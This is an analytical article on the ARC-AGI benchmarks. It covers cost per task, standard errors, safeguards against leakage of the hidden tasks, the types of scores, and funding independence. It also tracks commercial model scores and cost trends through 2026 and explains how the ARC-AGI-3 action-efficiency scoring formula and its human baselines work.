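Each published score comes from a single run. A run may cost up to $10,000, or about $83 per ARC-AGI-2 task. ARC Prize has let some runs exceed this cap on ARC-AGI-3, where a model may take many turns in each game. Claude Opus 4.8 exceeded it while playing 55 games, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize also published a GPT-6 Astra result that cost $26,000.

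The published result gives the score and the average cost per task. For example, ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reports that the model scored 61.4% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.04 per task using its highest reasoning level, and 56.0% and 46.0% at the two lower levels. Anyone can also see which public tasks the model solved at each level.

### Why the chart includes cost

The leaderboard chart plots each score against the cost per task, because readers can't tell from a score alone whether a system relied on blind search or some other massive computation. ARC Prize also treats low cost as part of what intelligence means.

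Results for two models from the summer of 2026 show why it helps to report cost alongside the score. ARC Prize's *Grok 4.6* (2026) gives the figures for Grok 4.6, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI.

| | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, max effort | Grok 4.6, medium effort |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 score | 89.0% | 87.5% |
| Cost per task | $0.02 | $0.30 |
| Cost of 100 tasks | $2 | $30 |
| Cost per correct task | about $0.02 | about $0.34 |

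The scores are practically equal, but Grok cost 15 times as much. Cost depends on the price per token as well as the number of tokens, so Grok didn't necessarily use 15 times as much computation. If the DeepSeek model used 20,000 tokens per task at $1 per million, each task cost $0.02. Grok could have reached $0.30 by doing far more reasoning, with 300,000 tokens at the same price, or by using 20,000 tokens at $15 per million. The chart would show the same point in both cases. Even the number of tokens is only a rough guide to computation, because a large model needs more computation per token than a small one.

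ARC Prize calculates cost per task from retail prices, which include whatever profit or discount the seller chooses. In 2025, The Decoder compared Grok 4, which scored about 68% on ARC-AGI-1 at roughly $1 per task, with GPT-5, which scored 65.7% at $0.51. The article noted that xAI could narrow the cost gap by changing its prices, which would make Grok 4 look more efficient without any change to the model.

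Some costs are estimates because the models have no retail price. In December 2024, Chollet announced that the o3 preview had scored 76% within the $10,000 limit (quoted in Willison 2024). The later estimate of $200 per task implies $20,000 for 100 tasks, twice the limit. ARC Prize says it used the price of another OpenAI model, o1-pro, for a later o3 estimate. Chollet also said that the run scoring 88% used 172 times as much computation as the 76% run, but the later dollar estimates for the two runs differ by a factor of about 100.

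Some cost differences are too large for such errors to explain. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) compares the o3 preview with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which also scored 75% but cost $0.49 per task. Even if the $200 estimate for o3 were ten times too high, Gemini would still have been about 40 times cheaper.

The chart is most useful for comparing one model at different reasoning levels. The price per token is normally the same at each level, so a higher cost mostly reflects more reasoning.

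| Grok 4.6 reasoning level | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 74.8% | 27.6% |
| Medium | 87.5% | 61.3% |
| High | 87.0% | 65.1% |
| XHigh | 87.0% | 67.1% |

More test-time compute helped this model at first but soon brought little benefit. Moving from low to medium reasoning more than doubled its ARC-AGI-2 score, but the next two levels together added only six points. On ARC-AGI-1, reasoning beyond the medium level didn't help at all.

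Like the contest limits, the cost axis leaves out training. A low cost per task is therefore good evidence that a model didn't use massive computation on each puzzle, but not that it avoided brute force through pretraining or practice on similar tasks.

### How much a few points mean

A score on 120 tasks depends partly on luck. If p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks, the standard error is:

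SE = √[p(1 − p) / n]

For a model that solves 85% of the 120 tasks, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 120), or about 3.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends roughly twice that in each direction, from about 79% to 91%.

This calculation treats the 120 tasks as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar puzzles. It accounts for luck both in which puzzles were chosen and in how the model happened to answer them. Averaging five runs of the test would reduce only the second kind of luck.

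Grok 4.6 solved 76 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 tasks at High effort and 76 at XHigh, but at each level it solved nine tasks that it missed at the other. More reasoning may have helped with some puzzles and hurt with others, though chance could easily explain much of the difference.

If two models each score around 85% and their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 4.6 points, so a gap of less than nine points could be chance. But all models face the same hidden tasks, so their scores tend to rise and fall together, and somewhat smaller gaps can be meaningful.

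The top scores on the leaderboard are too close to rank the models. In November 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, GPT-6 at 95.0%, and Gemini 4 Carbon at 94.2%. These scores correspond to 115, 114 and 113 of the 120 tasks, and the standard error at 95.8% is about 1.8 points, or two tasks.

Choosing the best of several runs also raises the headline score slightly. ARC Prize doesn't average repeated runs. It tests many models at several reasoning levels and features each one's highest score. Grok 4.6's headline score of 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 comes from medium effort, and it scored 87.0% at both higher levels.

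### Keeping the hidden tasks hidden

ARC Prize requires every model provider to sign a zero-data-retention agreement because the semi-private tasks pass through the providers' servers. Under the agreement, the provider must not keep a copy of the tasks or the model's answers. ARC Prize accepts that some tasks may leak anyway. A provider that kept the tasks would not have the official solutions, but its staff or a good model could work out most of them.

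This requirement delayed the testing of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic announced that, starting on June 9, it would keep all prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers who previously had zero retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of versions of a harmful prompt to find one that works. Anthropic's staff couldn't read the stored conversations by default, but approved reviewers could read one if an automated system flagged it.

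According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests under those terms but said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that Anthropic changed the policy less than three months after the launch, and Anthropic's page now describes an exception for some customers. ARC Prize has since published scores for Fable 5 of 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize dates both scores June 9, the day the retention rule took effect, so readers can't tell from the list when the test took place.

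ARC Prize also compares scores on public and semi-private tasks. When an outside developer submits an open-source system for verification, the two scores must be close:

| Version | Largest permitted gap | Expected difference |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 10 points | Higher on public tasks, which are easier |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3 points | Almost none |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 15 points | Higher on semi-private games, because the public ones are harder |

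A public score much higher than the semi-private score suggests that a system suits the published puzzles unusually well. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports that the 2020 contest winner scored 39% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks but only 17% on the semi-private ones. That 22-point gap would break the current rule.

The three-point limit for ARC-AGI-2 is strict. If a system that hasn't overfitted has an 85% chance of solving each task in two equally hard sets of 120, its scores on the two sets will differ by more than three points about half the time. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) marks 114 of the 120 public tasks, or 95.0%, as solved by the commercial model at maximum effort, but the semi-private score was 90.4%. Chance could produce that 4.6-point difference without any overfitting.

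For commercial models, ARC Prize tracks the gap between public and semi-private scores over time. It reasons that if semi-private scores catch up with public ones, the hidden tasks may have leaked. This check works best for ARC-AGI-1, where the public tasks were easier to begin with. On ARC-AGI-2, the gap started near zero, so it has little room to shrink. The gap also closes as scores on both sets approach 100%, even if no task has leaked.

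The comparison can't detect practice on similar puzzles either, because that would raise both scores. As another defense, ARC Prize releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year, so that the most important results come from tasks that have had less time to leak.

### Verified, community and company-reported scores

People often quote three kinds of ARC-AGI score without saying which they mean.

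| Kind of score | Who runs the test | Which tasks | How to recognize it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | ARC Prize | Semi-private | On the Verified Leaderboard; may carry an "ARC Prize Verified" badge |
| Community | Usually the developer | Usually public | On the Community Leaderboard, which names the task set |
| Company-reported | The company that made the model | Varies | In the company's own announcement, with no link to a verified result |

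A company can also quote a verified score in its announcement, so the source of the number matters more than where it appears. The leaderboard marks unofficial results, which may come from incomplete testing, as "preview." The chart also includes some contest entries, which ran under Kaggle's much tighter computing limits.

ARC Prize generally verifies a model offered through a commercial API only if the API earns more than $10 million a month, on the theory that a company with many customers has to build a model that is useful for more than one benchmark. This is a sensible safeguard against systems built only for ARC-AGI, but a large company could still build a useful model and also train it on ARC-like puzzles.

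ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* accepts a wider range of systems but leaves most scores unchecked, except those on the semi-private sets of the first two versions, which ARC Prize runs itself. Comparing entries requires checking which task set each one used, because the same system can score differently on different sets. On ARC-AGI-2, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model scored 2.0% on the semi-private set and 5.0% on the public evaluation tasks. The leaderboard's labels aren't always reliable. It lists the Tiny Recursive Model's 7.8% under public training tasks, but that score comes from the public evaluation set.

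ARC Prize has shown that a high public score can mean little. In April 2026 it added its own "Human Intelligence Harness", software with "maximum human intelligence" built in, and reported a score of 95.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Three months later, the best verified score on the hidden games was 30.2%.

Company-reported scores may come from different tasks, prompts or settings. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported results from the company's own harness, which preserved the model's reasoning and condensed long conversations. Chollet told The Decoder that such settings were acceptable if the company had not developed them for the benchmark and all API customers could use them. He ruled out a harness that contained knowledge of the benchmark's format. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies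 creates "a potential parity issue", but considered this tolerable if everyone reports the settings and cost.

### Funding and independence

Some of ARC Prize's money comes from the industry it evaluates. In November 2025, it announced donations from five AI companies to support ARC-AGI-3. Its policy also allows companies to donate computing time or API credits, which are valuable because one test can cost thousands of dollars.

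The policy forbids donors from influencing the choice of models, the methods or the timing of results, and gives them no special access to hidden tasks. ARC Prize publishes a list of its donors. Staff and board members must disclose any shares, advisory roles, or past or pending jobs at a company whose models ARC Prize tests, and stay out of decisions about testing that company's models or publishing the results. If ARC Prize tests a model before its release, it must publish the results within 30 days of the release, which prevents a donor from hiding a bad score indefinitely.

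An academic panel of the psychologist Todd Gureckis and the computer scientists Melanie Mitchell and Vishal Misra reviews the policy and methods, but doesn't check each result. Outsiders can check the procedure by rerunning the public tasks with ARC Prize's open-source software and comparing their results with the published answers. They can't rerun the semi-private tasks, so readers still have to trust ARC Prize for the scores that matter most.

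## Commercial models from GPT-3 to GPT-6.2: which kinds of scale raised scores

Between 2020 and November 2026, the best score by a commercial model on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 0% to 98.5%. Companies changed the models' size, training data and training method, and the computation spent on each puzzle, often all at once, which makes the effects hard to separate. But until mid-2024 they mostly changed size and data, and a few later comparisons hold enough fixed to be informative.

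| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | — |
| Mid-2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | — |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | 18% | — |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, two budgets | 75.7% and 87.5% | — |
| April 2025 | o3, medium effort | 53% | 3% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 31% |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 96% | 84.6% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% |
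| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |

### Pretraining: 10,000 times the scale for five points

Base models grew more than 10,000-fold, or about 13 doublings, between GPT-3 and early 2024. Scores rose from 0% to GPT-4o's 5%, or roughly 0.4 points per doubling.

The rate depends on which model marks the end of the period. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives semi-private scores of 4.5% for Gemini 1.5, 5% for GPT-4o and 14% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ending with Claude raises the rate to about one point per doubling, which is still very slow. Scores for models from the same year also differed by more than GPT-4o had gained on GPT-3 in four years. The later GPT-4.5, a much larger base model, reached only about 10%, according to Chollet in The Decoder.

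In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet explains the slow progress by describing a language model as a store of millions of small programs learned from human writing. A prompt retrieves one of them, and the model runs it. An unfamiliar puzzle requires the model to join several stored programs into a new one. On this view, a larger base model has more programs but is no better at joining them.

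If he is right, newer base models should still do badly, and models that can write out intermediate steps should do better. ARC Prize's *Which AI reasoning model is best* reported results from mid-2025 that fit both predictions. Two large models without reasoning, xAI's Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, scored 5.5% and 4.4% on ARC-AGI-1, and both scored zero on ARC-AGI-2. Grok 3 Mini, a smaller model that reasons, scored 16.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at its low setting and cost about a cent per task, almost the same as Grok 3. In spring 2026 the foundation found that the newest base models still did badly, which also fits the first prediction.

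These results don't show that Chollet's stored programs exist. A base model has to write out a large grid in one go, and it might fail just because it has no chance to notice a mistake. In September 2024 the first reasoning model, o1-preview, scored only four points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and took 14 times as long per task.

### Thousands of programs from one base model

In June 2024 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt showed how much a base model could do with more computation on each task. As he describes in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, he had GPT-4o write about 5,000 Python programs per task, each a guess at the rule. His software ran these programs on the example inputs, picked the 12 most promising, and showed GPT-4o their outputs. The model then wrote about 3,000 corrected versions. The software chose the answer by a vote among the programs that reproduced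 every example.

Greenblatt's method scored 50% on 100 public evaluation tasks, with a standard error of five points. Greenblatt allowed three attempts per task; with two, the method would have scored 48%. When ARC Prize tested GPT-4o on its own, it scored 9% on the public tasks.

Each doubling of the number of programs added about three points. Sampling without corrections reached 37%, so most of the score came from the number of programs, but corrections used computation far more efficiently. They added 13 points while increasing the number of programs by about 60%, an increase that would have added only two points at three points per doubling. Greenblatt estimated that without corrections, his best prompt would have needed 100,000 programs per task to reach 50%, and his first prompt 1.5 million.

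Greenblatt also cited the result as evidence against Chollet's claim that language models don't learn anything while they run. Choosing the best of a few thousand random Python programs would solve almost nothing, so the programs GPT-4o wrote must have been close to the right rule. He concluded that the model was learning something from the examples in its prompt, though much less than a person would.

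ARC Prize was less impressed. It pointed out that any brute-force search gains accuracy in this way, at a steady rate each time the effort is multiplied, and that search without any AI could solve at least half of ARC-AGI-1. That weakens Greenblatt's argument, since some of the puzzles he solved may have needed no learning. But blind search tries combinations of short grid operations, while Greenblatt's method wrote programs in a general language, where vastly more programs are possible. His method used a lot of computation, which GPT-4o's guesses made useful.

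### The o3 preview and the price of twelve points

In December 2024, OpenAI asked ARC Prize to test the o3 preview at two levels of compute. The model scored 75.7% on the 100 semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 with six samples per task, and 87.5% with 1,024. OpenAI had trained this version on three quarters of the public training tasks, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with.

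OpenAI's o3 wrote 33.5 million tokens in the smaller run and 5.7 billion in the larger one. Samples averaged about 56,000 tokens in both runs, so the extra computation produced more samples, not longer ones. OpenAI didn't explain how the system chose among the samples. Chollet guessed that another model judged the chains of reasoning as o3 searched through them.

Estimates of what this cost have changed several times, mainly because the preview never had a price of its own.

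| Estimate | Six samples, per task | 1,024 samples, per task |
|---|---|---|
| First figures, December 2024 | about $17 | about $3,000 |
| Press report, April 2025 | — | about $30,000 |
| Technical report, May 2025 | $200 | $20,000 |
| ARC Prize, revised December 2025 | $27 | $4,560 |

The $17 figure comes from Willison's *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, which gives an original cost of $6,677 for the 400 public tasks. Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3 costs way way more than you think* that the foundation had raised its estimate for the larger run from $3,000 to $30,000 after it began using o1-pro as a pricing guide. The May 2025 figures come from Chollet and colleagues. The latest revision uses o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens.

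At that price, the smaller run cost $2,680, or about $35 per point. The larger run cost $456,000 and scored 11.8 points higher, so each additional point cost about $38,000. Under the May 2025 estimates, it would be about $165,000. A point on this test is one puzzle, and ARC Prize says it had paid people about $5 per puzzle. Regardless of the price per token, each additional puzzle took roughly 1,000 times as many tokens as the earlier ones had on average.

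Chollet wrote that the result was more than brute-force computation. The smaller run supports this claim, because it scored 75.7% with only six samples, but the 12 points that the larger run added look much more like brute force.

When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. ARC Prize lists several possible reasons for the drop: the public version was a different model, could also handle images, was tuned for chat, had less computation available, and had no direct training on ARC-AGI tasks. With so many changes, it is impossible to tell how much of the drop was due to the reduced computation.

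### ARC-AGI-2: from 3% to 95.8% in 19 months

At first, more computation per task barely helped on ARC-AGI-2. In the mid-2025 results, o3-pro at high effort cost $7.55 per task, nine times as much as o3, and scored 4.9% against o3's 6.5%. The difference is only two puzzles, but it gives no evidence that the extra computation helped. The best score in those results was 8.6%, from Claude Opus 4.

Six months later, ARC Prize (2025) reported 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 at $2.20 per task. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at $0.81, and software from Poetiq raised that to 54% at $31. Poetiq's software is what Chollet and colleagues call a refinement loop. It proposes a solution, gets feedback on it, and revises it repeatedly. Greenblatt's correction step had used the same idea.

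The added 23 points cost about $30 per task, or $3,600 over 120 tasks. That works out to about $130 for each of the nearly 28 additional puzzles solved. A person would cost less, but the o3 preview's extra puzzles had cost about 300 times as much each, even on the easier benchmark. Poetiq reported a similar gain with Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 per task.

Chollet and colleagues cautioned that such software was still specific to one kind of problem and worked only if the underlying model's knowledge covered that problem well enough. They expected companies to build general versions into their own models. In early 2026, Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% at $13.62 per task, according to Vahdati and colleagues. It used no outside software and scored 30 points above Poetiq's result at less than half the cost. ARC Prize lists GPT-5.6 at 92.5% in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November.

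Deep Think uses a lot of computation, some of it apparently wasted. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens and Deep Think used 138,000. ARC Prize had seen a milder form of this in 2025, when o3 used more tokens at high effort than at medium effort to reach the same answers. The average cost of a run can therefore be much higher than the easier puzzles require.

### Why the cost fell so far

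The cost of scoring about 90% on ARC-AGI-1 fell even faster than scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | $1.88 |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 89.0% | $0.02 |

The cost fell about 390-fold in the first year and more than 200,000-fold over the whole 19 months, though the DeepSeek price is rounded to the nearest cent. On ARC-AGI-2, Poetiq scored 54% at a cost of $31 in December 2025. By the end of July 2026, ARC Prize had measured the same DeepSeek model at 61.4% for $0.04.

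Cheaper tokens explain little of this at the top of the market. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a price of $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, half the price ARC Prize assumed for the o3 preview. At $40, the preview's larger run would still have cost about $2,280 per task.

Most of the saving must come from using fewer tokens. Vahdati and colleagues attribute the first year's drop largely to running fewer samples in parallel. Going from 1,024 samples to one, which cost about $4.50 with the o3 preview, accounts for a factor of about 1,000. Shorter reasoning and cheaper models would have to account for the remaining factor of more than 200.

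Cutting the number of samples normally lowers the score. The o3 preview lost 12 points when it went from 1,024 samples to six, but later models scored higher with far less computation. Training must have given the later models what the preview got only through heavy sampling. It could have improved their general reasoning, given them more practice on similar puzzles, or both.

Vahdati and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that commercial models were narrowing the gap between their ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 scores only at orders of magnitude greater cost. They asked whether the field was closing the gap in reasoning or "merely masking it with scale". The DeepSeek result makes it much less plausible that extra computation on each puzzle is masking the gap, because that model cost only about two cents more per task on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1.

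### Did scale win after all?

Greenblatt predicted in 2024 that ARC-AGI would be one of many benchmarks that "just gets solved by scale". After the o3 result, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell suggested in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* that one might call the year's results "the bitter lesson of ARC". The phrase refers to an essay by the AI researcher Rich Sutton, who argued that large amounts of data and computation beat systems with human knowledge built in. The commercial record fits Sutton's argument in one respect, because general-purpose language models overtook the programs that relied on hand-written grid operations.

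Chollet took the opposite view, writing that you "couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results". He wrote that progress had required a new idea, a model that searches for a solution while it works on the puzzle. Companies then scaled up the new method.

The rates of return help to compare these views.

| What increased | Benchmark | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining scale, GPT-3 to GPT-4o | ARC-AGI-1 | 0.4 |
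| Programs sampled from GPT-4o | ARC-AGI-1 | 3 |
| Samples from the o3 preview | ARC-AGI-1 | 1.6 |
| Cost per task, with Poetiq's software added | ARC-AGI-2 | 4.4 |

The rates aren't strictly comparable. Scores tend to rise slowly near 0% and 100%, which makes GPT-4o and the o3 preview look worse than they would in the middle of the range. Doubling pretraining also costs far more than doubling the number of samples on a few hundred puzzles. Still, the rates in the table differ enough that it is hard to treat "scale" as one thing.

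Chollet's claim about GPT-4 is too strong if it means that extra computation was useless, because Greenblatt got 50% from a model of that generation. The claim is much more plausible for the o3 preview's score. Greenblatt projected that his method would need about two million programs per puzzle to reach 70%. Even at 100 tokens per program, that would be 200 million tokens, whereas the o3 preview scored 75.7% with about 335,000. The o3 preview was tested on different tasks, but these semi-private tasks were, if anything, harder. Something about the new model made it hundreds of times more token-efficient, though OpenAI hasn't revealed how much computation went into training it.

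Parameter count alone doesn't explain the later scores either. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and scored zero. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, with less than a sixth as many, scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 42.4% on ARC-AGI-2 in August 2026.

Among models that already reason, however, greater size does seem to raise scores. Anthropic released three models within about two weeks in the autumn of 2026. On ARC-AGI-2, Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 61.3%, Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% and Opus 5.5 scored 93.3%. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini and the larger Inkling 2 Small followed the same pattern, scoring 49.3% and 81.7%. The companies may also have trained the larger models differently, so size may not account for all of these gaps. They are much larger than any gain that four years of growth in base models produced on the easier benchmark.

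Together these comparisons suggest that a new training method came first and scale then made it work well. The method was not enough by itself, since o1-preview was trained to reason and scored 18%. ARC Prize's own commentary shows that this was unclear at the time. In September 2024 ARC Prize wrote that o1 had moved from memorizing answers to memorizing reasoning, and that new ideas were still needed. Three months later, Chollet wrote that the o series had fixed the fundamental limitation of language models. OpenAI may have changed its method between o1 and o3, or it may have mostly applied the same one on a larger scale, in which case ARC Prize had underestimated what scale could do.

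The foundation made a similar forecast in January 2026, when Chollet and colleagues wrote that high accuracy on ARC-AGI-2 required only engineering, while efficiency still required fundamental science and new ideas. Faisal reported that by December an offline contest entry had scored 91.25% on the contest's small computers. Either researchers found the new ideas within the year, or engineering achieved more than the foundation expected.

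Each generation of models also brought new training data, so higher scores could come from more exposure to ARC-like puzzles or from better reasoning. Either would also cut costs, and Vahdati and colleagues say they can't tell the two apart from the scores of larger models. To do so, a company would have to train several versions of one base model, adding reasoning training to some and ARC-like puzzles to others, then test them all with the same number of tokens.

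### Why so many models stop at exactly 98.5%

Ten entries in ARC Prize's results, dated from June to November 2026, score exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the highest score listed. They come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The semi-private set has 100 tasks, so each model lost one and a half tasks, for example by failing one completely and getting one of two test inputs wrong on another.

All ten models probably fail the same one or two puzzles, since models making independent mistakes would be unlikely to all get the same score. ARC Prize lists each model's best result from several reasoning levels, which pushes scores toward the maximum, but that should be 100%, so this doesn't explain why they share a lower score.

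Those puzzles may be very hard for language models, but a flaw in them would explain the pattern better. The ten models range from 89.2% to 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, so one would expect the strongest to solve at least one more of their test inputs than the weakest. Only ARC Prize can check whether an official answer is wrong, or whether the examples fit several rules equally well and the models all applied a different one from the author's.

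If an official answer is wrong, 98.5% is effectively a perfect score. A higher score would be suspicious because a model could reach it only by making an error that happened to match the official answer or by having seen that answer.

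## ARC-AGI-3: scoring by the number of actions taken

On the first two versions of the benchmark, a system that tries thousands of programs before finding the rule gets the same credit as one that finds it immediately. ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a player takes while learning an unfamiliar game by playing it, and a system that needs many more actions than a person loses most of the credit. ARC Prize chose this measure partly to penalize brute force. It penalizes blind trial and error inside the game, but not computation between moves or practice on similar games beforehand.

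### A game with no instructions

In ARC Prize's game cd82, the screen shows a container and, in the top left corner, a small target picture. One key rotates the container and another dips it in paint. The player wins a level by rotating the container the right way before dipping it, so that the paint reproduces the target. No text explains this, so a new player has to press keys, watch what changes, and guess what the picture is for. ARC Prize reports that eight of the 11 people who tried the game finished all six levels.

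Every game appears on a 64-by-64 grid. The games are turn-based because ARC Prize wanted to test reasoning rather than reflexes. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They named each game with a four-character code because a descriptive name could give away the goal.

The public games have six to ten levels each, starting with an easy tutorial, and later levels build on earlier ones. In the game ar25, the player first has to learn that pieces move in mirror image, and then in the second level that the line of reflection can move too.

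To keep the games different from one another, the designers asked whether one program could play two of them and be at most half as long as two separate programs combined. If one 100-line program could replace two 100-line programs, the games were probably too similar.

ARC Prize also wanted to rule out lucky wins. Its software maps the positions a player can reach in a level and estimates how often random moves would win. The limit is once in 10,000 tries, though ARC Prize allows random moves to win more often in the tutorials. Random play wins the first level of one public game, ls20, once in 355 tries.

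This limit alone wouldn't stop a program that made many attempts. ARC Prize built its game engine to run at 1,000 frames per second, and at that speed 10,000 tries of 50 actions each would take about eight minutes. A preview contest in 2025 showed that searching could work. The winner, StochasticGoose from Tufa Labs, used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the picture. It scored 12.58% and finished 18 levels. *ARC-AGI-3* describes both leading entries as exploring widely to try to win by chance. Dries Smit of Tufa Labs discussed with interviewer Tim Scarfe why StochasticGoose's performance collapsed once the organizers began scoring action efficiency.

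### The scoring formula

An action is any move that affects the game. Reasoning and tool calls don't count. For each level that a system finishes, let h be the human baseline and a the number of actions the system took:

Level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

If the baseline is 10 actions and the system takes 100, the score is (10 / 100)² = 0.01, or 1%. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, whereas the unsquared ratio would give 50%.

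In official tests, that 1% can't occur. To save money, ARC Prize stops a run once the system has used five times the human baseline on a level, here 50 actions. The lowest possible score for a finished level is therefore (1/5)², or 4%.

The score for a game is a weighted average in which each level's number is its weight, so the fifth level counts five times as much as the first. Here is an invented game with five levels:

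| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | System's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.15 (the maximum) | 1.15 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 50 | Not finished | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 6.46 and the weights add up to 15, so the game score is 6.46 / 15, or 43%. A game score can't be higher than the weighted share of the levels the system finished, which here is 10 / 15, or 67%. The benchmark score is the average of all the game scores.

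The text of the foundation's paper gives the maximum score for a level as 115%, but its equation limits h / a to 1.15 and then squares it, which allows 132%. The current rules, in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, set the maximum at 115%. The choice makes little difference in the example, where the paper's equation would give 44%.

A system can earn more than 100% on a level by using fewer actions than the baseline, and this can make up for using more on another level. In a six-level game, a system that earned the maximum on the first five levels could use 26% more actions than the baseline on the last and still score 100%. A perfect score therefore doesn't require matching the baseline on every level, although ARC Prize has described it that way.

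The cutoff may also matter more than ARC Prize suggests in its paper, which describes the effect as negligible because a level that takes more than five times the baseline would earn less than 4% anyway. But the levels come in order, so a system that learns slowly and runs out of actions on the first level scores zero, even if it would have played the later levels well. In a six-level game, those later levels carry 20/21 of the weight.

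### Who sets the human baseline

About ten people played each game, all for the first time. For each level, ARC Prize uses the median number of actions among the players who finished it. If an even number of players finished, it uses the higher of the two middle counts.

The baseline was stricter at launch, when it came from the second-best player. ARC Prize found that at least one level forced an early choice that could make even a skilled player take extra actions, so one lucky run could set an unreasonable standard. In April 2026, ARC Prize switched the baseline to the median player and raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. Together, the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

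ARC Prize launched the benchmark claiming that humans could solve 100% of the games while leading AI systems scored below 1%. The blogger momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, calls this comparison "basically p-hacking" and argues that the designers chose measures that guaranteed high human scores. The two figures do measure different things, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* also pointed out. The human figure means only that at least two people solved each game ARC Prize kept, as with the tasks in ARC-AGI-2, while the AI figure is the action-efficiency score.

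A typical person would score well below 100% on that measure. In ARC Prize's counts for the 25 public games, people finished every level of a game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. The baseline leaves out everyone who got stuck. In bp35, for example, only two of 14 players finished the last level, and the slower of the two set its baseline. OpenAI estimated from the official gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

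Squaring also makes weak models look worse. If a model finishes only the first level of every six-level game and takes three times as many actions as the baseline, it has finished a sixth of the levels but scores (1/3)² × 1/21, or 0.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 got the same score in the spring.

Even without squaring, that model would score only 1.6%, compared with OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average tester. The gap was very large, though the critics are right that the launch figures exaggerated it.

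The human tests favor the models in one way: ARC Prize paid participants $5 for each game they finished, however many actions they took, so they had little reason to limit their actions. OpenAI says models aren't told how the test is scored either, but a company that wants a high score can train its models to use fewer actions.

### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

These are verified scores on the 55 semi-private games:

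| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | — |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | — |
| July | GPT-5.6 | 7.8% | — |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | — |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays to find out why the two models scored below 0.5%. Most often, a model identified what a key did but not what it was for. In the game cd82, Claude Opus 4.7 had identified the key that rotated the container by its fourth move and the key that applied paint by its sixth, but it never used them together to copy the target. GPT-5.5 mistook the game for a sand simulation or a color-flooding puzzle.

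A win could also mislead a model. Opus finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions on the false assumption that a click teleported its character, which happened to work on that level. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, and Opus never recovered from its mistake.

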